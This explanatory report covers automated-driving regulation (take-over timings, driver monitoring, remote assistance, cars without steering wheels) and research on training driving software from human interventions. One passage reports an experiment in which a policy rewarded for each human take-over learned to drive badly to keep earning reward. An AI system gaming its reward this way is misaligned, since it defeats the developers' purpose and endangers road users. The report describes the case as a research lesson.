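| 30 s | Warns the driver |
| 45 s | Issues a take-over request and suspends films or games on its own screens |
| 49 s | Makes the request more insistent and adds a haptic signal |
| 55 s | Can begin an automatic stop, with hazard lights on |
| About 64 s | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

The car may treat the driver as unavailable sooner, and it should if it has a camera that recognises closed eyes. If it waited the full 55 seconds, it would travel about 2 km before braking. The ADS drives throughout, so the delay is dangerous only if something happens that the ADS cannot handle.

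Ten seconds between the request and the stop is long compared with the take-over times in the experiments. The average take-over time and buffer that Liang and colleagues calculated add up to less than nine seconds. On the illustrative curve of take-over times, about 27 drivers in 10,000 would need more than ten seconds, so the car would begin to stop before they took over.

But the ten seconds are a minimum wait before the automatic stop, and the driver may have much less time before a hazard. For a motorway exit or another expected event, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop beforehand if nobody responds. For an unexpected obstacle, it only has to make the request once it detects the obstacle. At 108 km/h, the speed of the car in the lorry example, the regulation requires the sensors to detect obstacles at least 106 metres ahead, which is 3.5 seconds of driving.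 Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 90 metres, so braking must start within about half a second, far sooner than the driver who needed 5.5 seconds to press the brake could manage.

The regulation therefore makes the ADS responsible for avoiding the crash. The system must prevent any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and it can brake as hard as necessary. After a severe failure, it can begin the automatic stop immediately. This division of work fits the evidence on human drivers well, provided the sensors detect the lorry.

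The requirements are weaker on where the car stops. The car must choose the least risky place it can reach, but a car that cannot change lanes by itself will stop in its own lane, even on a motorway.

The regulation also controls how a driver switches the automation off. The driver can do so by steering deliberately, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Braking without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a take-over request, but the ADS keeps steering. Karimi and colleagues found that using the pedals was the fastest way to take over, and this rule keeps most of that speed without leaving the car unsteered. Once the automation is off, the system must not switch automatically to Level 2, which removes one source of mode confusion.

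After a takeover request, the car can also hand over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but it must first confirm that the driver is attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mostly at the road ahead. The video experiments suggest that a driver can pass this check well before knowing what is in the next lane.

Every such car must record its take-over requests, how the driver switched the system off, and any automatic stops. These records could eventually show how often real owners fail to respond, which experiments cannot. They will be less useful for measuring take-over times, because the timestamps are in whole seconds and may be off by a second, while the average take-over lasts less than three seconds.

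### Looking away at Level 2

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. Its original 2024 text, published on EUR-Lex, sets deadlines for a car travelling faster than 10 km/h to respond to an inattentive driver.

| Response | After the driver looks away | After the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
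| Alert to take control immediately | 13 s | No separate limit |
| Car starts to stop by itself | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 650 metres in 18 seconds. A Level 3 system has to deal with whatever it meets in that distance, but a Level 2 system may miss it. In the experiment by Horrey and Wickens, drivers responded more slowly after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, and even the first limit is about three times that long. But a warning after 1.6 seconds would interrupt many harmless glances at a map, and drivers might learn to ignore it. That is a reason to count glances over time, as AttenD does, instead of shortening the timer.

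The regulation goes partway towards this. A driver counts as attentive again after looking back at the road for a sufficient time, at least 0.2 seconds. Ford's timer used the same figure, and it let the San Antonio driver keep returning to his screen. However, the regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by making the driver look back for longer. It does not specify how many looks are too many, so the protection depends on what each manufacturer proposes and the approval authority accepts.

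The regulation does not bind Ford in the United States, but it already requires two other things the NTSB wanted from Ford. A car with such a system must have automatic emergency braking, and the driver must not be able to set the system to cruise at a fixed amount over the speed limit. The regulation also limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, about three times the push in the earlier torque example.

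The rules are changing quickly. According to a notice from the United Nations (2025), amendments have been binding since 26 September 2025. A UN working party approved another set in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes the newer set as covering car-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than motorways, periods without hands-on requests, and stronger monitoring. Countries have six months to object to an amendment, so even if the vote succeeded, the newer set could not have come into force by early December.

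The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a car might overtake without the driver's approval while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It argues that looking ahead doesn't prove a driver is mentally ready. The crashes in the Level 2 test-track experiment support this.

China and Norway asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each new version adds uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. This explains the frequent amendments but doesn't answer the question. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but still had reservations, because the new features might make Level 2 too similar to automated driving.

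A separate regulation deals with distraction in ordinary driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that 35 countries voted for it and none against. The regulation is based on an EU rule that requires cars travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. A driver who is steering may therefore get a warning sooner than Regulation 171 requires for a driver supervising a Level 2 system.

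### What the rating bodies test

Safety ratings have no legal force, but a bad one can reduce a manufacturer's sales, and testers can change their criteria faster than treaty members can amend a regulation. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, tests driver monitoring during ordinary driving. The protocol it used from 2023 to 2025 rewarded cars that warned the driver after a single look away of 3 seconds, or after short looks away that added up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. A glance back at the road ended the count only if it lasted about 2 seconds. New protocols replaced this one in 2026.

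The San Antonio driver would probably have reached the 10-second total well before the crash, unless an earlier long look at the road had reset the count. Of the published limits for monitoring, this one best fits how he was distracted.

The IIHS rates Level 2 systems on whether they monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, how their warnings escalate, and what happens if the driver doesn't respond. A system should give a visible and audible alert within 15 seconds, and add a third kind of alert or begin to slow the car within 20. A system also loses credit if it works with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off.

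In its first ratings, in March 2024, the IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise. A good rating would still be limited evidence of safety, because 15 seconds is a long time to look away on a motorway. The IIHS limits are better suited to catching a driver who has stopped supervising than one who keeps glancing at a screen.

### A global regulation without a stopwatch

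On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The 1998 agreement does not oblige members to accept one another's approvals, but each country is expected to start bringing some or all of the rules into its own law, according to a Federal Register notice.

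Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

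The new rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must provide most of the proof. It must have its safety management audited, present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and keep reporting on the cars after they go on sale. Japan's representative explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) that the rules rely on these measures more than on tests with a fixed pass mark. The law firm Sidley noted that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

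This approach has a practical advantage, because a robotaxi in a city and a lorry on a motorway face different hazards and a single time limit might suit neither. But a manufacturer may have to argue for its own take-over time instead of meeting a figure such as Regulation 157's ten seconds. Approval authorities will then need to know what makes such an argument convincing, including whether it must cover the slowest drivers or only the average. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document, submitted to the forum's November session, that is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently.

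The rules distinguish features that need a person to take over from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that needs a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted proposals to add requirements to the handover rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A car would have to strengthen its warnings if the driver did not respond, and suspend films or games when the handover began. Regulation 157 already requires both. The new regulation covers many more kinds of vehicle but appears to require less of them on these points.

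Other proposals go further than Regulation 157. The ADS would release control gradually and could take it back if the driver was not controlling the car safely. Drivers would have to be in a position to use the controls and respond appropriately, which is better evidence of readiness than a hand on the wheel. The proposals would also let a car give early notice without starting the handover. Early notice helped drivers prepare in the tablet experiment.

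### Few limits for remote workers

Regulation 185 uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, which means disabling an automated feature from a distance. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, pointed this out in an April 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In October, the UK suggested distinguishing between remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It proposed agreeing on definitions first and perhaps adding requirements later. The most important of these, as the San Francisco power cut showed, would cover how an ADS should behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

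Since 1 December 2025, a German ordinance has allowed remote driving on public roads in approved areas, as a five-year trial, and it treats the remote person as the vehicle's driver. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials order a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The law also requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. The California law addresses the delays that emergency dispatchers faced in the San Francisco power cut, but it does not limit how long a stuck car may wait for an answer from a remote assistant.

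The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, has published a voluntary best practice on remote assistance.

The US may eventually set federal limits too. On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill with standards for latency, reporting, and remote assistants' location and qualifications. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance for companies, which may include a chapter on remote assistance. The public can comment until at least 31 July 2027.

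A latency limit would need an exact definition of the delay it covers. The remotely driven car in Luxembourg would easily meet a limit of 300 milliseconds on network latency, even though its loop delay was about half a second. For remote driving, it would be far more useful to limit the loop delay and require the car to slow or stop when the delay exceeds that limit.

Even a well-written latency limit would do little for remote assistance, because the network causes little of the wait. Rules could instead require companies to report their slowest response times, how often cars act on wrong answers, and how long stopped cars block traffic. A common definition would address the companies' objection that such figures are hard to compare, and companies could give any trade secrets to a regulator in confidence.

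### Cars with no steering wheel

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to charge for rides in robotaxis that have four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, though Zoox still needed state and local approval. NHTSA had also proposed a rule in June that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals, which was still pending at the end of July, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the existing standards were written when nobody imagined a vehicle that could drive itself. The UN forum in Geneva has similarly amended about 90 regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without a driver's controls.

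Passengers in such a car cannot intervene by driving it. At most they can ask the ADS or the company's staff to stop, and the car then has to carry out the request. In a sudden emergency, this probably makes them only slightly less safe, because a passenger who is reading or talking, and has had no take-over request, would rarely understand the danger and reach a control in time. Removing the controls also prevents anyone from grabbing the wheel by mistake or as a joke.

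The lack of manual controls matters more once the car has stopped in the wrong place. Nobody can climb into a Zoox robotaxi and drive it away, as the police officer in Austin did with the Waymo car, so the company needs another way to move the car quickly when its software, connection or remote assistants fail.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely. Outsiders would struggle to judge their safety from crash reports because, according to the IIHS, most companies do not report how far their automated vehicles drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated.

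## How does driving software learn from human interventions?

The take-over records that Regulation 157 requires can help authorities judge a system's safety. Developers can also use recordings of take-overs to train the next version of the software. The simplest method trains the software to copy what the person did after taking control. Later methods also use what the software was doing just before the take-over, and the long stretches in which nobody intervened.

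### Why copying good drivers is not enough

In imitation learning, a policy learns from recordings that pair each situation with an expert's action. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the software to predict what the driver did. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so hours of recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the kerb. If the car drifts half a metre to the right, the scene no longer resembles the training data. The software's next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further, a problem researchers call compounding error.

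Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose the software makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in the situations an expert would meet (ε = 0.0001). A one-minute journey has *T* = 600 decisions, so the chance of a mistake along the way is about *T*ε, or 6%. In the worst case the car never recovers, and the mistake spoils up to *T* steps. Multiplying the two gives the classic bound:

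extra bad steps with plain copying ≤ *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε

A journey ten times as long can therefore go wrong 100 times as badly.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It lets the software make its own mistakes and asks the expert about them:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
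4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

The training data then include the view from the kerb, because the policy has driven there. In a racing game with a track floating in space, more laps of human driving did not help a policy that only copied, since the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. The same thing happened in a Mario game, where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only copied never learned how to get past one it was pressed against.

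DAgger's bound grows in proportion to the length of the journey:

extra bad steps with DAgger ≤ *u* × *T*ε, plus a constant

Here *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert drives from then on. The table assumes that the expert can always repair a mistake within 20 steps, or two seconds, and leaves out the constant.

| Journey | Decisions | Bound for plain copying | Bound for DAgger |
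|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 36 steps (3.6 seconds) | 1.2 steps (0.12 seconds) |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 3,600 steps (6 minutes) | 12 steps (1.2 seconds) |

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because DAgger's error rate includes situations caused by the policy's own mistakes, where further mistakes are more likely. The advantage disappears if mistakes are irreparable. If a car goes over a cliff, no driver can recover, so *u* grows to *T* and the two bounds are the same. The proof also requires on the order of *uT* training rounds, or 12,000 for the one-minute journey, although 15 were enough in the racing game.

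These bounds are upper limits. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that plain copying can also achieve an error that grows only linearly, given a particular training penalty, a consistent expert, and software flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Under those conditions, and without further assumptions, asking the expert more questions brings no guaranteed improvement.

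Steering is harder than that result suggests, because a steering angle can take any value and the software will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a simple copying policy can then grow exponentially, even in a system that settles down if left alone. At ten steps a second, a 1-centimetre error that grew by 10% at each step would exceed a metre within five seconds. In their simulation of a deliberately difficult case, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. But these are worst cases, and when Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot, whose movements are also continuous, its error did not grow with the length of the task.

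One way to avoid this problem is to have the policy plan and execute a short sequence of actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines this technique further. Another way is to train on more varied expert driving. Take-overs can provide some of this variety because they begin where the software has gone wrong.

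### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger works well if the expert is a computer program that can label thousands of situations without tiring. But a human expert has to indicate how they would steer while the software is steering the car. In the basic version, the expert turns a wheel that has no effect on the car. In another version, a weighted random choice at every time step determines whether the car follows the expert's steering or the software's.

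Both versions remove the feedback people use to steer well. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, feels the car respond and adjusts. If the car responds only some of the time, the steering seems to lag, and the driver may turn further to compensate, as remote drivers do when their video is delayed. The software then learns from those overcorrections.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over (HG stands for "human-gated"). The software drives until the person judges that the car is in danger. The person then takes sole control, steers back to safety, and hands control back. The developer adds only the driving from the take-over to the training data, retrains the policy, and uses the new version in the next round.

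The researchers tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. The test vehicle was real but the obstacles were simulated, so a safety driver watched the actual surroundings while a second person, who could see the simulated obstacles, operated an extra steering wheel and pedals. All three methods started from the same 10,000 examples of human driving and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the coin-toss version of DAgger, the person's steering took effect 85% of the time in the first round and about 44% in the last.

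| Training method | Collisions on the test vehicle | Times the vehicle left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that the policies trained by copying and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre, which is too short to tell whether DAgger or HG-DAgger drives better. In the simulations, which are better evidence, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to spoil the expert's steering, but did not test this directly.

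The take-overs also helped identify situations that the system was likely to handle badly. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured how much these disagreed each time the person took over. They set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the measurements. The simulated car crashed 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. Remote assistance depends on a car asking for help when it needs it, and a developer could use such a threshold to decide when the car should ask or slow down.

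HG-DAgger suits only tasks in which a person can recognise danger and react quickly. It also discards most of what happened on the drive.

### Three signals in one take-over

Driving software can learn from how a person steers during an intervention, which is the signal HG-DAgger uses. The timing of the intervention also suggests that something was wrong just before it. If the person did not intervene during the previous ten minutes, the driving was presumably acceptable, even where the person would have driven differently.

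Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, built a method around all three signals. Their policy gives every possible action a cost score and chooses the lowest. A score of zero separates acceptable actions from bad ones, and training adjusts the scores to satisfy three rules:

- An action well before a take-over should score zero or less.
- An action shortly before a take-over should score more than zero.
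- During a take-over, the person's action should score lower than any alternative.

If the software scores an action at −0.4 and the person takes over a moment later, the second rule produces a penalty of 0.4. Training then raises the score, which makes the next version less likely to choose that action. In the experiments, "shortly before" meant the last 15 steps, during which the small test car covered about 3 metres. The researchers chose this window because the car planned 15 steps ahead. If the supervisor took over late or inconsistently, some actions would be misclassified.

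A simple example shows why the timing matters. At a fork, the supervisor always has to intervene after a left turn but not after a right turn. If the software always goes left but then copies the supervisor's recovery perfectly, its error under HG-DAgger is zero, because HG-DAgger measures error only during the recovery, while Expert Intervention Learning penalises the left turn itself.

Spencer and colleagues compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale car learning a sharp right turn.

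| Method | Human-controlled steps before it stopped crashing | All steps before it stopped crashing | Jerkiness after all 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Still crashing after 1,680 | Still crashing after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped crashing sooner than Expert Intervention Learning but weaved through the turn. Its training data consisted largely of recoveries, which are jerky even when a good driver makes them. Expert Intervention Learning took twice as many steps in total but drove almost as smoothly as the human, apparently because it had also learned from the uneventful stretches. The test used a toy-sized car on one corner, though in simulation Expert Intervention Learning also needed less data than the other methods.

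Treating a lack of intervention as approval is reasonable only if the supervisor would have intervened when the software drove badly. The driver in San Antonio never intervened, so software trained on that recording in this way would learn that driving into a stationary car was acceptable.

### High values for human actions, low values for overridden ones

Reinforcement learning usually trains software by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Trial and error is dangerous on a road, and a reward formula for good driving is hard to write. In a preliminary experiment described in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) gave the software a reward of +1 whenever a human took over and gave a demonstration. The software learned to drive badly all the time, because bad driving kept the human in control and so kept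 earning rewards.

Their alternative, first presented in 2023, attaches the numbers to the actions themselves. When the person takes over, the system records both what the person did and what the software would have done in the same situation. Training pushes the value of the first towards +1 and the value of the second towards −1:

penalty = (value of human action − 1)² + (value of overridden action + 1)²

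The policy then chooses whichever action has the highest value, so it gains nothing by provoking a take-over with an action worth −1. A second rule extends these values to the rest of the drive, where nobody intervened, by setting each action's value slightly below that of the best action available next. If the discount is 1% per step, an action ten steps before one worth +1 is worth about 0.90. These values help the policy choose ordinary driving that leads to good situations. The policy completed 86% of its simulated test drives with the second rule and 22% without it.

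Unlike Expert Intervention Learning, the second rule does not mark the seconds before a take-over as bad. Its formula can give a high value to a poor approach followed by an excellent recovery.

In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the policy learned to drive its route in only 16 minutes, with a human in control for about 1,200 of 20,000 steps. The experiments also showed that the software has to be easy to supervise. When the researchers let the policy choose its actions partly at random, which is common in reinforcement learning, the car wobbled so much that people struggled to respond when it suddenly swerved. The policy's success rate in one simulator fell from 73% to 20%.

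Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, took the idea to a real vehicle in October 2025. Their version, H-DSAC, estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number, which is meant to help the software handle uncertainty. Both groups ran tests without human help in the same driving simulator:

| Method | Successful drives, Peng and colleagues | Successful drives, Li and colleagues |
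|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 7% | 0% |
| HG-DAgger | 5% | 30% |
| Proxy value propagation | 86% | 80% |
| H-DSAC | Not tested | 83% |

The gap between H-DSAC and its predecessor is small enough to be due to chance. H-DSAC also had fewer crashes per test drive, 0.31 against 0.65. HG-DAgger's jump from 5% to 30% shows how much these results depend on the set-up and the human supervisors. In both cases, the researchers were testing their own method against older ones.

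The real vehicle started with an untrained policy and learned on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. The driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

| Steps | Time at ten steps a second | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 17 minutes | Almost random driving and frequent take-overs |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | 67 minutes | Car began to drive straight, at an unsteady speed |
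| About 50,000 | 83 minutes | Take-overs rose as traffic became more complex |
| About 60,000 | 100 minutes | Take-overs fell again |
| About 80,000 | 133 minutes | Car completed the training route without help |

Li and colleagues report that the whole training run of 100,000 steps took about two hours, though at ten steps a second it would have taken nearly 2.8. Either time is very short, partly because the policy did not have to learn to interpret raw sensor data. Other software had already converted the data into 240 distances to nearby objects, the car's position in its lane, and a list of 30 checkpoints ahead. After training, the vehicle also handled an obstacle, a parked car and a busy junction on a second route. Li and colleagues do not report how many test drives the vehicle made or how often the driver had to step in during them, so its reliability is unknown.

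### How much human driving does the software need?

A developer with a capable driving model may want to correct it without starting again. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, did this with three existing models in CARLA, a driving simulator. People watched the models drive and corrected them from a keyboard. A small additional network then learned two things from the recordings: what a person would do, and how likely a person would be to take over. The car blends the two sources of commands accordingly:

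command = *P* × predicted human command + (1 − *P*) × original model's command

In one recorded example, the model steered at −0.16 and the person at −0.34. If the network predicts the person's steering correctly and estimates the probability of a take-over, *P*, as 0.8, the car steers at about −0.30.

Driving scores rose for all three models. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each traffic violation. On the longest routes, the best model's score rose from 27.0 to 35.6 out of 100, but its violation factor worsened from 0.72 to 0.65. The other two models showed the same pattern. The cars may have driven further and so had more chances to break a rule.

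Shi and colleagues also limited how much human driving the network could learn from, using the best of the three models.

| Maximum frames of human driving | Long routes | Short routes | Very short routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,500 | 26.5 | 48.6 | 60.1 |
| 3,000 | 30.7 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| 4,500 | 33.9 | 55.8 | 70.2 |
| No limit | 35.6 | 64.0 | 72.6 |

With only 1,500 frames, the model did slightly worse than with none on two of the three sets of routes. Interventions typically lasted 2,000 to 3,000 frames, and the researchers suggest that the network had too few examples to predict when a person would take over. Cutting off a correction partway might also teach the car to start a manoeuvre without finishing it. The drops are small and come from three test runs, so they may be noise, but the gains from longer interventions are much clearer. The test concerns how long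 people drove, not how late they stepped in.

Repeated rounds of correction and retraining mattered more than the supervisors' skill. The model scored only about one point higher with corrections from experienced drivers than with corrections from inexperienced ones. Training once on a fixed set of recordings, without DAgger's loop, lowered the score to 12.7, less than half the model's score with no human data.

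Other researchers add another stage of training. *TakeAD* (2025) first trains software to copy experts' take-overs using DAgger, then trains it to prefer the better of two choices. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) uses take-over data to refine models that combine vision, language and driving. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) aims to learn from imperfect take-overs.

### What companies disclose

Tesla has the most visible system for collecting interventions from customers. In spring 2026, it added a menu to Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 feature, for drivers to report why they took over. According to Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026), the options were initially "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other". Tesla soon replaced "Other" with "Navigation" after owners complained.

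A take-over is much more useful for training when the driver gives a reason, because the steering data alone do not distinguish a near-crash from a change of plan. The menu did not cover every reason. Teslarati's writer sometimes takes over to reverse into a parking space near a charger, a choice the software did not yet offer. None of the menu options fits, so the writer selects "Preference" and Tesla receives a complaint about driving that was fine.

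The question also appears at an awkward time, just after the driver has resumed driving. Autoblog.nl's *FSD is de toekomst, en daar werk je maar aan mee* reports that the question stayed on the screen until the driver answered. An early version of the menu filled the whole screen. Tesla later made it smaller and combined it with a request for a voice memo, which drivers can record without looking away from the road.

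People also review the recordings. A Reuters investigation, published by Telegraph India as *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, describes hundreds of workers in Utah who label good and bad driving in video from customers' cars and report problems to engineers. Jacobs's *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* reports that the clips include last-second interventions. Former employees said that drivers had to intervene more often after some software updates and less often after others, so more data did not bring steady improvement. They also described spending weeks labelling lane markings and kerbs on particular routes before public demonstrations. Better driving on those routes may therefore have little to do with interventions.

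Much less is public about training on test drivers' interventions. Kelly and colleagues' work received funding and a test vehicle from a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker SAIC, which shows interest in the method but doesn't show that SAIC uses it in its products. California's reports on test drivers' take-overs were designed to inform the regulator and don't show which recordings a company used for training.

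Motional gives the clearest account of learning from remote assistants, saying that path plans reviewed by its staff can become training data. Such data need checking too, because software trained on the wrong answer from Austin would learn to treat active school-bus signals as inactive.

The public accounts omit most of the details needed for a comparison with the research, including how many seconds before a take-over a company treats as bad driving, whether it counts an hour without interventions as good driving, and how many take-overs reviewers discard as uninformative.

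## What do late or unclear interventions do to learning?

Suppose a driving policy lets a car drift towards the edge of its lane at 0.3 metres per second. The car starts with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so its wheels reach the line after 3 seconds. A second later, the supervisor takes over and steers back to the middle. The recording contains a good example of recovering from the edge of the lane, but none of correcting the car when it is only 10 or 50 centimetres off centre. Like the robot that veered towards a tree, software that copies this recovery may learn only to correct late.

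### Which moments take the blame

Expert Intervention Learning treats a fixed window of driving before each take-over as bad, which helps only if the window is about as long as the intervention delay. The table shows a 1.5-second window applied to the drifting car, on the assumption that the software began to steer back when the wheels reached the line, but too gently to reassure the supervisor.

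| Time since the drift began | What happens | Is the software making a mistake? | Label from the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | Car keeps to the middle | No | Good |
| 0 to 2.5 s | Car drifts | Yes | Good (wrong) |
| 2.5 to 3 s | Car drifts | Yes | Bad |
| 3 to 4 s | Software steers back | No | Bad (wrong) |
| After 4 s | Person steers back | Not driving | Example to copy |

Three and a half of the four seconds before the take-over are mislabelled, so training would encourage the drift and discourage the attempt to correct it. A 4-second window would cover the whole drift but still penalise the correction. If the supervisor next took over after only 1 second, the longer window would also penalise 3 seconds of good driving.

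Counting back from the take-over also assumes that people respond to one particular mistake. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, analysed how eight people supervised a simulated robot arm. People tended to intervene when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps, even though its actions were about as good then as when they did not intervene. Their corrections were also worse than their complete demonstrations of the task, which is a reason not to copy the corrections too closely. Drivers may behave differently because a drifting car, unlike a stalled robot arm, is dangerous. But they could well intervene for the same reason when a car hesitates at a junction.

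### Learning from how late the person was

Zhu and colleagues developed a method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), that uses a rough estimate of the delay to work out which driving led to the take-over. It assumes that supervisors add up the errors they see over the last 30 steps and intervene when the total passes a threshold, α:

sum of errors over the last 30 steps > α

If the software makes an error of 0.1 at every step, a supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and one with a threshold of 2 takes over at the twenty-first. If the error is 0.05 per step, the total never gets far above 1.5, so the second supervisor never intervenes. Either supervisor can take over immediately after one very large error.

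People can't state their threshold as a number, so Zhu and colleagues asked them to choose one of four labels after each intervention:

| Label | Situation when the person intervened |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A mistake that would cause a crash within 10 steps, a large slowdown or a clear missed opportunity |
| 3 | Certain failure unless the person acted immediately |
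| 4 | A crash, or a take-over too late to prevent failure |

These labels record how bad the situation had become, which measures the delay only indirectly. If another car cuts in suddenly, a supervisor who reacts at once might still have to choose 3.

LfDI then learns a cost for each action by comparing pairs of 30-step stretches. Suppose one stretch ended in a take-over at threshold 3 and another passed without a take-over at threshold 2. The errors must add up to more than 3 in the first and at most 2 in the second, so the first should cost more. If the threshold in the second stretch had been 4, the comparison would not show which should cost more, because a distracted supervisor might have let worse driving pass.

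The cost model turns the two totals, *A* and *B*, into a probability that the first stretch is worse:

probability = e^*A* ÷ (e^*A* + e^*B*)

With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. If the model had the totals reversed, the probability would be 12%, and training would adjust the costs. Over many comparisons, actions that often precede take-overs but rarely occur in quiet stretches should end up with high costs. Steering back to the middle of the lane is common in quiet stretches, so its cost should stay low even if it sometimes comes just before a take-over.

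Comparisons alone leave the scale of the costs too loose. LfDI therefore also takes actions from the person's driving, adds a random error to each, and trains the model to give a cost equal to the size of the error. Finally, it retrains the policy to minimise

(cost of the software's action)² + (software's action − person's action)²

plus a term that discourages extreme network weights. The second part applies only where a person was driving. The first applies everywhere, so it can teach the software about the drift even though nobody demonstrated how to avoid it.

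### What the highway results show

People supervised the software in three simulated driving tasks. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Failed runs, highway | Failed runs, roundabout | Failed runs, left turn at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
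| Learning from people's comparisons of recordings | 83% | 32% | 46% |

On the highway, LfDI drove about 80% further than HG-DAgger, at a slightly lower speed. Expert Intervention Learning was the fastest but always failed, apparently because it treated too much dangerous driving as acceptable. LfDI's advantage over HG-DAgger was much smaller at the junction. The difference in failures there was little more than the spread in the results, and the two methods completed the turn about equally often. Other simulated cars sometimes crashed at the junction and blocked the road, which limited how well any method could do. The highway also supplied the most interventions, more than 2,200.

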